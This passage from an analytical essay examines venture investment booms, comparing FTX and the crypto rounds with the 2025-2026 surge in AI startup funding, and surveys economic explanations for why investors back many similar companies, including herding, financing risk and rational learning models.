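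Sequoia, the venture firm that had backed Google, invested $213.5 million in FTX through two funds. It wrote the stake down to zero and told its limited partners that it had run a "rigorous diligence process" (The Block, *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless*, 2022). It added that billions of dollars in gains had offset the loss (CoinDesk, *FTX Investment Now Worth Zero, VC Giant Sequoia Says*, 2022). Sequoia's partners later apologised to investors, said that Bankman-Fried had misled them and promised better checks (The Block, *Sequoia Capital apologizes to investors after $150 million FTX loss*).

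Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investor, lost more. Bloomberg's *Singapore’s Temasek Writes Down $275 Million FTX Investment* (2022) puts its stake at $210 million in FTX's international business and $65 million in the American one. Temasek had spent about eight months checking FTX, including its audited accounts, according to ZDNET's *Singapore state investment firm to write down $275M in FTX*. It had believed that FTX made its money from fees and carried "no trading or balance sheet risk". Afterwards Temasek said that its belief in Bankman-Fried's "actions, judgment and leadership" appeared to have been misplaced, and that checks could not remove every risk.

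That last point is true, and a determined fraudster can fool auditors as well as investors. But the most important thing to establish about an exchange is whether it still has its customers' money, and the checks failed to do that. The investors could also absorb their losses. Temasek's stake was less than 0.1% of its portfolio, and Sequoia's gains on other investments more than covered its loss. The stakes were much higher for FTX's customers, who may have been reassured by the investors' famous names.

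### What survived

Exchanges did well as a group. Venture funds put roughly $4 billion into crypto in the first quarter of 2026, and about $2.6 billion of that went to companies in trading, exchange, investing and lending, according to Galaxy. The tokens that exchanges issue also held up unusually well. They make up about 2% of the tokens that Blockworks Research followed for at least two years, but 7 of the 22 that beat bitcoin, a group that also includes ether.

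Stablecoins survived too. These are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, so people can use them for payments without betting on the price. In 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act to regulate them. Late that year Tempo, which is building a blockchain for stablecoin payments, raised $500 million.

Defenders of the booms point to the successful companies that the money funded. Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* argues that today's large crypto companies were once small and speculative, and that many venture-backed firms have since found products that customers want. Perhaps the best example is Binance, which raised its first money through an ICO in 2017 and became the world's largest crypto exchange.

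The argument is weaker for the rest of the money. Kraken, another large exchange, and Tether, the leading stablecoin, both started before the ICO boom, so the booms may have helped them grow but did not create them. Exchanges also earn a fee on every trade, whether or not the token is any good, so some of their success came from the same speculation that cost most token buyers their money.

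## How large is the AI wave, and how alike are its companies?

Crypto startups never raised much more than $30 billion of venture money in a year. AI startups in the United States alone raised $209 billion in 2025 and $356 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026).

| Period | All US venture investment ($ billion) | AI ($ billion) | AI's share | Everything else ($ billion) |
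|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 152.5 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 |

AI's share of venture funding grew in 2023 even though AI startups raised less than the year before, because funding for other startups fell by more than a third. Since then, funding for other startups has stayed at roughly $100 billion a year, and nearly all the growth has come from AI. For comparison, internet companies raised 39% of American venture money in 1999.

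AI companies' share of American venture deals stayed at 43% from 2025 to the first half of 2026, while their share of the money rose by 20 percentage points as their rounds got bigger.

Worldwide, AI's share of venture money rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, according to OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI startups get 53 per cent from 2025 venture capital investment* gives lower figures, from just under 23% to 52.7%. In both series, the share about doubled. Estimates of total venture funding in 2025 also differ, with $427 billion from OECD, $440 billion from the data company Crunchbase, and $512 billion from PitchBook, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Small deals often reach the databases months late, and each data company probably defines "venture capital" differently.

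### The quarters of 2026, with and without the giants

Crunchbase initially counted about $300 billion in venture funding worldwide for the first quarter of 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Crunchbase attributed $242 billion of this, or 81%, to AI. But $188 billion went to four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving-car company Waymo. The figure for the four comes from *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, by Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) of the venture firm Creandum.

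All four are AI companies, so their funding counts in both figures. Without it, venture funding worldwide in the record quarter was $112 billion, of which $54 billion, or 48%, went to AI.

The same subtraction can be done for the next two quarters. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates* (Riley, 2026) gives Crunchbase's figures for the second quarter, when Anthropic raised $65 billion. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures. The largest rounds that quarter were $5 billion each, raised by the data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence.

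| Quarter of 2026 | Worldwide total ($ billion) | AI's share | Rounds removed ($ billion) | AI's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 81% | 188 (four companies) | 48% |
| Second | 205 | over 70% | 65 (Anthropic) | over 56% |
| Third | 159 | 64% | 10 (two companies) | 62% |

AI's headline share of venture funding fell through the year, but its share rose when the largest rounds were excluded. The fall seems to come from the absence of giant deals, not from investors cooling on AI startups in general. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, since they depend on how many of the largest rounds are removed. The third-quarter share was also 14 points higher than a year earlier.

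Crunchbase has since revised some of these totals upwards, and other trackers report higher ones. KPMG's *Global VC investment reaches US$560.4 billion at mid-year* (2026) puts the second quarter at $227.4 billion, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's third-quarter figure as $170.9 billion. In an investor's newsletter, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, Dominguez (2026) reports $515.8 billion for the United States through September, with 82.7% going to AI. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, with a little under 70% going to AI.

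### What the giant rounds left for everyone else

Five American companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, 73% of the national total, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* reports that Anthropic's $30 billion round was larger than all the American deals under $100 million combined. OpenAI's round was four times the size of Anthropic's.

The money has spread out somewhat since. Worldwide, four companies took 63% of it in the first quarter. In the second quarter, 16 companies with rounds of at least $1 billion took 53%. In the third quarter, a record 27 such companies took about a third, and half of that quarter's total went to companies founded since 2022.

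Funding for rounds under $100 million has stayed roughly steady in dollars, but its share has fallen because larger rounds have grown. By Stanford and colleagues' figures, these smaller rounds took 43.8% of American venture money in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. In dollars, that is about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first six months of 2026.

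The number of new companies also seems to be growing. Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 American startups raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set a record. This seems to conflict with reports of falling deal counts, such as the 26% drop in American deals that Fritjofsson and Sellers give for the first quarter. Late reporting probably explains part of the difference, because PitchBook adds an estimate for deals that have not yet been reported, which raw counts leave out.

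### Forty per cent of what?

Crunchbase calculated that over 40% of seed and Series A investment had gone into rounds of $100 million or more, according to Garfinkle's *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (2026). Fortune, which published the article in January 2026, misreported this share of dollars as a share of deals in its headline, which said that 40% of seed and Series A rounds were clearing $100 million.

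Large rounds can make up a much bigger share of the money than of the deals. Garfinkle lists three such rounds from those weeks: $480 million for the AI lab Humans&, $300 million for Ricursive Intelligence and $252 million for Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. Suppose investors also funded 500 ordinary startups with $3 million each. The three big rounds would then make up 41% of the money and 0.6% of the deals. The actual median American seed round is roughly $3 million, so the headline could not have been right. Even the correct figure covers only about four weeks, and a couple of large rounds could change it substantially.

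### What the AI label covers

These totals count companies that carry the AI label, but they don't measure how alike those companies are. They can also include relabelled businesses. The OECD, for instance, identifies AI firms partly by automatically searching their descriptions for keywords. PitchBook's list of 15 leading American unicorns tags 13 as AI, including the payments company Stripe, the payroll-software company Rippling and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. All of them may well use AI, but they are not copies of Anthropic or of each other.

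Founders have a reason to call their startups AI companies. In 2026, the median pre-money valuation at Series A was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for others, according to Stanford and colleagues. Faster growth may explain much of that gap, but founders who see it will probably still mention AI in their pitches.

AI startups are more concentrated in some industries than in others. Walker (2026), in *Do You Have to Build AI to Raise VC Money Today*, used Carta's data on 23,680 startups that had raised between $250,000 and $5 million. AI startups accounted for 63% of the rounds in business software and over 60% in education technology. Their share was about 40% in financial technology and hardware, and less than a quarter in medical devices, energy and biotechnology.

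This still falls short of measuring similarity. One business-software startup in that 63% might sell a tool for drafting sales emails and another a tool for testing databases, and the two might never compete for customers. A proper measure would compare what the companies sell and to whom. Without one, we have to look at particular groups of companies.

### Three counts of the neolabs

Investors use the word "neolab" for a startup that raises large sums for research before it has a product. The founders are usually well-known AI researchers. The standard example is Safe Superintelligence, which announced itself in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months and reached a $32 billion valuation less than a year later, still without a public roadmap.

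Three venture firms have tried to count such labs. Leonis Capital's report is available in a Chinese translation published by Sina Tech (2026). Radical Ventures published *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by its partners Rosenberg and Kotite. NEA published *The Neolab Wild West* (2026), by Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues.

| Venture firm | Labs counted | Amount | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion raised since 2024 | Wide, including robotics, drug discovery and Chinese labs |
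| Radical Ventures | over 40 | over $40 billion raised since 2024 | Researcher-led labs, without frontier labs such as OpenAI |
| NEA | 86 | $1.68 trillion in valuation | AI research labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

The gap between Leonis and Radical comes mostly from their definitions. Leonis includes makers of humanoid robots and military drones, and Mistral, a French company that already sells its models. Timing may matter too. Radical says funding for neolabs has been doubling every two quarters, so counts made a few months apart could differ by tens of billions of dollars.

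NEA's $1.68 trillion figure is the sum of company valuations, not of money raised. General-purpose AI labs account for 93.6% of it, almost all from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The remaining 6.4%, about $108 billion, comes from the other labs on the list. The list includes DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company and raises no venture money. The total was already out of date when it was published in June 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined valuation of $1.8 trillion by the end of May.

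All three firms are investors, and at least two have stakes in the companies they describe. Radical lists 15 model companies that it backs and NEA names three, with World Labs on both lists. Both firms end by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. Leonis is less enthusiastic and points out that only 16 of the 119 labs it lists have disclosed any revenue. Together, the counts support only the conclusion that there are at least several dozen neolabs and that they have raised at least $40 billion.

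### Are the neolabs making the same bet?

Radical Ventures argues that they are not, and describes six research directions, each with its own reason for thinking that today's leading models will fall short:

- **World models** (World Labs, AMI, Decart) learn from video and sensor data to predict what will happen next in an environment, on the theory that training on text will hit a ceiling.
- **Recursive self-improvement** (Recursive, Inherent) means models that propose and build in improvements to themselves.
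- **Reinforcement learning** (Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection) has agents learn by trial and error in simulators, in the hope that they will discover things humans have not written down.
- **Continual learning** (Core Automation, Adaption Labs) would let a model go on learning after its release. Current models stay fixed once their training ends.
- **Diffusion** (Inception Labs) produces a whole block of text and then refines it, which could be much faster than writing one word-piece at a time.
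- **Energy-based models** (Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes) score complete answers against a set of constraints and search for the best one.

The labs' different lines of research are a real answer to the charge of copying. If text models do reach a limit, the world-model labs could do very well while a faster way of generating text is worth little. An investor with one lab from each line would spread risk better than someone who owned shares in all nine dot-com pet-food sites. Many of Leonis's 119 labs differ even more, since a humanoid robot and a new drug have almost nothing in common as research problems.

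There are reasons to discount Radical's argument, though. Radical has invested in at least three of the labs it uses as examples. Most of the six lines already have two or three funded labs each, so labs within the same line still resemble each other. The sorting is also questionable, since Radical puts Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, whereas Garfinkle calls it a "data efficiency lab". Outsiders can hardly tell which is right because, as Leonis notes, the labs keep most of their technical results private and seldom report them in comparable form.

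Labs with different methods can still fail for the same reason. They compete for the same few researchers and the same chips, and computing accounts for well over half of a typical neolab's spending. Leonis puts 60 of its 119 labs, with 60% of the money, in a group whose research is both expensive to test and slow to sell. These labs will need several more funding rounds, so they share a large risk if investors pull back.

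The neolabs also all compete with the frontier labs, which have raised nearly $400 billion and can adopt a method that works. Joshi and colleagues point out that every advance in model design over the past three years has been reproduced in open-weight models, which anyone can download. A neolab might therefore be right about the science and still have little to sell.

Something similar has already happened to an earlier group. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 startups that looked like front-runners in early 2024, most of them model developers. By February 2026, nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Some had changed strategy because they could not keep up with the leading labs.

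### Coding assistants

A wrapper is a product built mainly on another company's AI model, with its own interface, data or workflow. Wrappers are cheap to start, and two of them may send their users' requests to the same model. In an interview in the PitchBook-NVCA report, Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures placed wrappers in a "commodity middle" where many venture firms are investing. Dua was promoting a fund that invests elsewhere, but her description fits much of the market.

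Coding assistants are probably the most heavily funded category. Anysphere makes Cursor, a program for writing and editing code with an AI model's help. The company raised $900 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion, according to the OECD. Its valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion over the whole year, according to S&P Global.

Its rival Cognition is best known for Devin, an agent that can be given a programming task and returns the finished work. Cognition raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its valuation to $26 billion. It raised more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site. Joshi and colleagues describe a third company, Factory, whose agents can save what they learn on one job as reusable skills for the next.

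Cursor began as an editor in which programmers accepted or rejected suggestions, while Devin's users handed a job to an agent and checked the result. The products have since become more alike. Cursor now also runs agents, and Cognition, Devin's maker, bought the editor Windsurf in 2025. Both companies have also trained their own models, so "wrapper" describes them less well than it did.

Startups that build coding tools on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models compete with their own suppliers. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex, so these startups pay the model companies for every request and also have to win customers from them. Fritjofsson and Sellers expect model companies and falling prices to squeeze AI startups that lack a strong brand, economies of scale or customers who would find it hard to leave. Training its own model doesn't guarantee that a startup will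 escape this pressure. Radical Ventures cites Magic and Poolside, two labs that set out to build models for code, as examples of startups at risk of being overtaken by Codex and Claude Code.

Even so, SpaceX announced in the first half of 2026 that it would buy Cursor, one of the companies in this crowded category, for $60 billion. An investor who had turned Cursor down at a $2.6 billion valuation because they thought there were already enough coding assistants would have missed a return of about 23 times, before dilution.

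## Why do investors fund so many companies with the same idea?

Cursor's early investors did well in a crowded category, and every boom has a few similar successes. These help explain why a fund will back one more coding assistant, but not why so much money becomes available at once or why investors don't put it in less crowded categories.

### Money that arrives late

A pension fund deciding how much to put into venture capital has to rely mostly on old results. This year's returns come largely from investments venture firms made seven to ten years ago, as Janeway and colleagues point out, while the money it commits now has to earn its return over the next seven to ten. Venture firms also take several years to invest what they raise. For example, an endowment might get excellent results in 2026 from startups its funds first backed in 2017, and so commit more money to a fund that opens in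 2027. That fund could still be investing in 2031, fourteen years after the investments that prompted the decision.

Early in a boom, venture firms have too little money to fund all the promising startups. A new technology can multiply the number of these startups within a year or two, but firms raise a fund only every two or three years, and new partners learn the job slowly, through a kind of apprenticeship. Gompers and Lerner contrast this with snack-food companies, which get sales data from supermarkets every day and restock the shelves within days. Because venture funding adjusts so slowly, high early returns in the internet years drew in more money than the remaining opportunities could use.

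Institutions add to the swings in venture funding because many try to keep a fixed percentage of their money in each kind of asset. For example, an endowment with a 10% target for venture might hold $900 million in listed shares and $100 million in venture funds. If share prices rise by 30% before the venture funds update their valuations, the endowment is $27 million short of its target. If share prices fall by 30% instead, it has $27 million too much in venture capital and stops making commitments. Hot markets also bring more exits, so the funds return cash just when institutions want to hold more venture capital, and the institutions have to commit even more to reach their targets.

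Venture firms tend to spend the extra money on bigger investments rather than more of them. A firm with eight partners who can each look after ten companies will hold about 80 companies whether it has $500 million or $2 billion, but its average investment will rise from about $6 million to $25 million. Gompers and Lerner note that fast-growing firms also share fewer rounds with other firms, since a sole investor can invest more in each company. Investing alone leaves them without a second opinion when it would be most useful.

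Something like this seems to be happening now. *Venture Capital Is Not Healthy* (Walker, 2026) reports that funding for American startups on Carta rose 130% in two years, while the number of rounds hardly changed.

### Money chasing deals

It is hard to prove that extra money raises startup valuations, because money and valuations would also rise together if startups had become better. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals*, tried to separate these explanations using more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995. They needed a change in the supply of money that had little to do with startups' prospects, so they used the flow of money into buyout funds, which buy mature companies, usually with a lot of borrowing. Many of the same institutions invest in both buyout and venture funds, so both kinds of fund receive more when those institutions become keener on private investments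 in general. But interest in buying mature companies has no obvious connection with the quality of new startups.

They found that when commitments to venture funds doubled, startup valuations rose by 7% to 20%. A startup worth $20 million before the new money went in would instead be priced at $21.4 million to $24 million. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity, and the changes in valuation seemed unrelated to how well the companies eventually did. This is consistent with investors bidding against each other for a limited number of attractive deals.

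The method isn't perfect, because a strong economy could both send money to buyout funds and improve startups' prospects. Gompers and Lerner partly allowed for this by controlling for share prices. The effect is smaller than talk of "floods" of money suggests. After the dot-com crash, annual fundraising by venture funds fell by 93% in two years. If the 1987–1995 relationship had held over such a large change, the fall in fundraising alone would have cut valuations by 23% to 50%. The median valuation fell by 57%, but share prices were collapsing at the same time.

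All this concerns prices. It doesn't explain why investors crowd into the same idea, since an investor who thinks coding assistants have become too expensive could buy into a battery company instead. Economists have several explanations for the crowding.

### Safer to be wrong together

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a model in which managers have good reason to think this way. They copy each other's investments and ignore their private information. This is bad for society but sensible for the managers, who care about their reputation for ability in the labour market.

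In the model, only some investors are skilled, and nobody knows which ones, including the investors themselves. Skilled investors tend to reach the same conclusion because they pick up the same real information, while the others are in effect guessing. Two investors who agree are therefore more likely to both be skilled than two who disagree.

For example, suppose half of all investors are skilled. Skilled investors all reach the same verdict on a startup, which is right 80% of the time, while unskilled investors judge at random. One fund has already invested in a startup that seemed to have a 50% chance of success. A second fund does its own research and has doubts. The first fund's approval and the second's doubts cancel out, so the second fund still puts the startup's chance of success at 50%. The table shows how likely observers would then think the second fund was to be skilled, if they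 assumed its decision reflected its own research. Before the decision, they put that chance at 50%.

| The second investor | If the startup succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Keynes's remark goes a little too far for this case, since a fund that alone refuses a bad deal still looks better (53%) than one that fails along with another fund (46%). But following the first fund into a failure does little harm to the second fund's reputation, while refusing a success does a lot, so the second fund follows. Observers who understand this will stop drawing conclusions from the second investment. The second fund's doubts stay private, so a third fund can't learn from them.

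Herding does not generally require skilled investors to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein believed it did, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is necessary only if the project starts out as an exactly even bet. If it looks slightly better than even, a second investor will follow a first who invests, even when skilled investors err independently. If enough investors decide in turn, herding becomes certain.

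The model fits venture capital in one respect. A fund's final results take so long to arrive that limited partners have to judge a firm by other things, including the other firms it associates with. The limited partners' own staff are in a similar position. Prof G Media, a business newsletter, notes that the people who run pension funds and endowments have to answer for their returns and find it safer to choose large, well-known venture firms when the whole industry is doing badly.

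The model fits venture capital poorly in other respects. Investors in the model care only about reputation, whereas venture partners also keep a fifth of the profits. Observers in the model can see every refusal, but limited partners mostly see what a fund bought. They can easily see when a fund holds no AI company. Partners are therefore probably under pressure to own something in the fashionable category, and an imitator may meet that need as well as the original.

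### Learning from what others do

Investors can also herd without caring about their reputations. In two models published in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues, investors risk their own money and treat other people's decisions as evidence. Suppose two respected funds have each backed a warehouse-robot startup, and a third fund's research on a similar company is discouraging. The third fund may reasonably conclude that two favourable judgments outweigh its own unfavourable one, and invest. A fourth fund sees three investments, but the third adds no information, because that fund would have invested whatever its research had found. If later funds reason the same way, twenty might invest in warehouse robots based on only the first two funds' judgments.

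Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding, to distinguish it from reputational herding. The two look the same from outside but call for different remedies. If investors are copying each other to protect their reputations, limited partners could help by rewarding well-reasoned independent choices even when they turn out badly. That would do nothing about statistical herding, because each investor is already trying to make money. Publishing funds' research would help more, but few funds would ever do it.

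### Betting on the next investor

Early investors have a more practical reason to follow fashion. They rarely have enough money to support a startup until it makes a profit, so they depend on later investors to keep funding it. A seed fund therefore needs to predict which startups later investors will want, as well as which are good.

In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) examine what happens when investors change their predictions about whether others will keep funding a startup. In their model, investors are rational and there is always enough money to fund every worthwhile project. Even so, a startup with unchanged prospects can lose its funding because investors expect others to withdraw. In October 2008, as the financial crisis deepened, Sequoia partner Douglas Leone wrote to a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash in the bank was in trouble.

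For example, a hypothetical startup needs $10 million. With that money, it has a 20% chance of success, a 30% chance of clear failure and a 50% chance of an inconclusive result. If the result is inconclusive, another $10 million would give it a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, a larger company will buy it for $40 million.

When investors expect money to be plentiful, the second round is worth funding because it costs $10 million and offers a 40% chance of $40 million, which is worth $16 million. This makes the first round worth $11 million, with $8 million from the chance of immediate success and $3 million from the chance to continue. That is more than the first round costs, so investors fund it.

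Now suppose everyone expects funding to run out. The buyer expects the startup to run out of cash soon, before it can become a serious rival, so it offers only $24 million. At that price, the second round is worth $9.6 million and costs $10 million, so nobody funds it. The first round is worth only $4.8 million, so nobody funds that either. The shortage that investors expected therefore happens, even though the technology is as good as before.

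In an earlier version, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011) compare this to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. A field can settle into a state where everyone invests or one where nobody does. The argument depends on the sale price, because without a link of this kind, a rational investor could ignore the panic and fund the startup anyway. Employees leaving a shaky company, or customers putting off buying from it, could also create such a link.

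An investor could protect a startup by giving it enough money at the outset to survive a funding drought. In the example, the investor would have to hand over $20 million before the first result, and the company might spend it all even if that result was bad. The investor gives up the least by doing this when a company's prospects are fairly clear and the most when the company is highly experimental, because the right to stop early is a large part of what makes experimental companies worth trying. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that some very novel technologies may need a hot market to get started.

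The same reasoning makes it risky to be a contrarian and buy at low prices when others are leaving. A low price on a battery startup's first round doesn't help much if nobody else is going to fund its next three. A seed fund with $50 million may think batteries are the better idea and still invest in an AI company, because it knows who will pay for the next round.

There is some evidence that startups lose funding for reasons unrelated to their own work. Janeway and colleagues cite a study by Richard Townsend, who found that venture firms with more money in information technology during the dot-com boom were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology startups, when the boom ended.

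It is less clear how much of the crowding this explains. Parry, an economist at Cambridge, estimates a model of startup financing in which difficulties with later funding do least harm to projects that pay off quickly and have plenty of potential buyers. Software fits that description better than most science does. In the model, the share of venture-backed startups in software and services would fall from 61% to 53% without those difficulties, still more than half.

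Financing risk also explains why investors crowd into one field better than it explains why they fund copies. If later funding is likely to go to AI, investors have a reason to stay in AI, but they could still fund companies working on thirty different problems.

### Following the stock market

Share prices offer a clue to what later buyers will want. A fund that expects to sell in five years cares which companies stock-market investors favor, because those investors may buy shares in its companies directly, and because a startup that might go public has more bargaining power with acquirers.

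Investing more when share prices rise is not always a mistake. Janeway and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein of investments from 1975 to 1998. When share prices in an industry rose, the venture investors with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most, and their results did not suffer. They seem to have been recognising an opportunity rather than following the herd.

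This finding concerns the most experienced investors, but a boom also brings in many people with little experience. The data also stop in 1998, before the two years in which venture funds raised the most money. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar, whom Janeway and colleagues cite, found that venture firms start more funds in good times and that lower returns tend to follow. Both findings could be true if experienced investors get in early and newcomers earn the lower returns. The stock market can also mislead both groups, as it seems to have done with disk drives.

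### A few large buyers

Late-stage money has become concentrated in a few firms. The top 50 firms raised more than half of all venture capital from 2014 to 2018, according to Lerner and Nanda, cited by Janeway and colleagues. A seed fund trying to predict what later investors will want may therefore be predicting the tastes of a few dozen people.

In a 2021 working paper summarised by Janeway and colleagues, Shai Bernstein, Tim McQuade, Ramana Nanda and Ben Roth found that since 2014, rounds at valuations above $1 billion had brought a lot of late-stage money into the market, but the number of startups receiving early funding had fallen. The fall was greater in industries that received more late-stage money.

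One explanation is that venture partners have limited time, so a few partners with a lot of money will make a few large investments rather than many small ones. A startup that receives $500 million can then outspend rivals that might have had better products. Early investors know this, so they gather around the startups that already look promising instead of funding a wider range of approaches, and customers have fewer versions to choose from. If the same late-stage money were spread across more, smaller rounds, early investors would have reason to fund more experiments.

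This would explain why several funds compete to get into the same neolab. It would explain large numbers of similar startups less well, because in the model early investors back fewer companies. The latest evidence is mixed. Walker's figures show more money going into about the same number of rounds, which fits the model, but the PitchBook-NVCA estimates for the first half of 2026 suggest that first-time venture rounds are on course for a record number. Perhaps money is concentrating in the top companies while cheap AI tools make it easier to start small ones.

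### How many rivals can one prize support?

An investor who has allowed for all this might still fund the thirtieth company in a category if the potential payoff is big enough. Whether that makes sense depends heavily on the price. Suppose a fund invests $20 million in an AI lab, later rounds dilute its share by half, and the lab will end up worth either $50 billion or nothing.

| | At a $200 million post-money valuation | At a $1 billion post-money valuation |
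|---|---|---|
| Share bought | 10% | 2% |
| Share after later rounds | 5% | 1% |
| Value if the lab succeeds | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 0.8% | 4% |

If thirty equally good labs compete for one such prize, and one of them is certain to win it, each has a 3.3% chance. At the lower valuation, that is four times the chance the fund needs, and the fund could invest in all thirty for $600 million and collect $2.5 billion. At the higher valuation, each lab is a bad investment, and investing in all thirty would lose $100 million.

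It may also be that none of the thirty labs will ever be worth $50 billion. At the lower valuation, investing in any of them breaks even on average if there is a 24% chance that one will be. At the higher valuation, even certainty would not be enough. The example ignores fees and the years that the fund has to wait for its money, both of which raise the probability needed to break even. To triple its money on average, a fund would need the lab it backed to have a 2.4% chance of becoming that valuable if it invested at the lower valuation, or 12% at the higher one.

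In practice, no investor thinks it is buying an average lab. A fund might believe that its choice has twice the usual chance, or 6.7%, and pay the higher price. That fund could be right. But if all thirty labs find investors at that valuation, and each investor thinks its lab's chance is at least 4%, their estimates add up to at least 120%. Some of the estimates must be too high, which is the mistake that Sahlman and Stevenson saw in disk drives.

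The number of prizes matters just as much. With three prizes of $50 billion and thirty labs, each lab has a 10% chance of winning one, and the higher valuation looks cheap. Labs that lose might still be sold, perhaps to a larger company that wants their staff. Many arguments about whether there are too many AI labs depend on whether the market will look like internet search, where one company took most of the business, or like cars, where a dozen large makers survive.

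### Crowding without folly

New industries filled up with similar companies long before venture funds existed. Michael Gort, Steven Klepper and Elizabeth Graddy documented this early rush, and the later shakeout, for 46 products. At first, it may not be clear what a new invention is for. Janeway and colleagues mention that the telephone was used early on to broadcast entertainment to homes, and that people took decades to settle on the profitable uses of electric power.

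Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald's model of the tyre industry and a separate model by Klepper also produce this rise and fall, without any uncertainty about what customers want. Sensible decisions can lead in several ways to a crowd of entrants followed by mass failure, so the pattern is weak evidence that investors were foolish.

Venture investors may also fund more startups because testing them has become cheaper. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines how venture investing changed after cloud computing arrived in 2006 and let startups rent computers by the hour instead of buying them. Investors turned to "spray and pray", giving small sums to many startups, supervising them lightly and abandoning most of them after the first results. This approach makes sense if a small test reveals a lot, so it fits a seed-stage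 AI wrapper much better than a neolab that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing before anyone knows whether its method works.

Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that rational learning can also make share prices boom and crash. Their model begins with a new technology that might raise or lower productivity. Rebuilding the whole economy around it at once would be reckless, but a small trial costs almost nothing and might show that the technology is worth adopting. The trial is more valuable when the technology is more uncertain.

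Each good result from the technology's trial raises expected profits, but also makes the whole economy more likely to come to depend on the technology, at which point investors can no longer diversify away its risk. Expected profits affect share prices more than this risk does at first, but less later.

Investors in the model never expect a crash, and on average they earn a fair return. The rise and fall in share prices looks like a bubble partly because people study only the technologies that succeeded, such as the railway and the internet, and conclude in hindsight that the fall was predictable. An investor in internet shares in 1995 did not know whether the internet would succeed like the railway or fail like the airship.

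Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses a standard formula to show that uncertainty by itself can also make shares worth more. A share that pays a $1 dividend is worth $20 if the dividend is sure to grow by 5% a year and investors discount future money at 10%. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, because the higher growth rate raises its value far more than the lower one reduces it. If investors then lower the odds of the higher rate from 50% to 40%, the value drops 16%, to $46.67. On this view, the price-to-earnings ratios of AI shares should fall as it becomes clearer what AI is worth, but nobody can say when.

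Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on the internet and American railways before the Civil War. Between 1997 and 2002, shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange became three times as volatile and twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market. US productivity growth sped up after 2002, as it should if companies had just adopted a useful technology on a large scale. Railway shares also became more sensitive to the market in the 1850s and fell further than other shares around 1857. These results agree with Schultz's explanation of the dot-com crash.

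The tests are less convincing on timing. Pástor and Veronesi place the end of the internet revolution in 2002, when share prices reached bottom and volatility peaked, but they have little separate evidence that large-scale adoption became certain that year. Their model also treats the "new economy" as a single unit, so it can explain why internet shares rose and fell as a group but not why nine companies wanted to sell pet food.

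### What would tell the explanations apart?

Much of the usual evidence for herding, such as crowded markets, high prices and mass failure, is also consistent with investors acting sensibly. The explanations differ more in what they imply about how investors make decisions, and researchers can test some of those differences.

If investors are funding many companies to find the right version of a product, the companies should differ in ways that matter to customers, and investors should move money to the better versions as results come in. If investors are herding, the companies should be more alike, and investors should keep funding them even after customers' preferences are clear. Testing this would require a measure of how similar the companies are, which funding databases lack.

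Some venture firms score each startup internally before investing. If partners give a startup a low score but invest soon after a famous firm does, they are putting that firm's judgment ahead of their own. That would point to herding, though it wouldn't show which kind.

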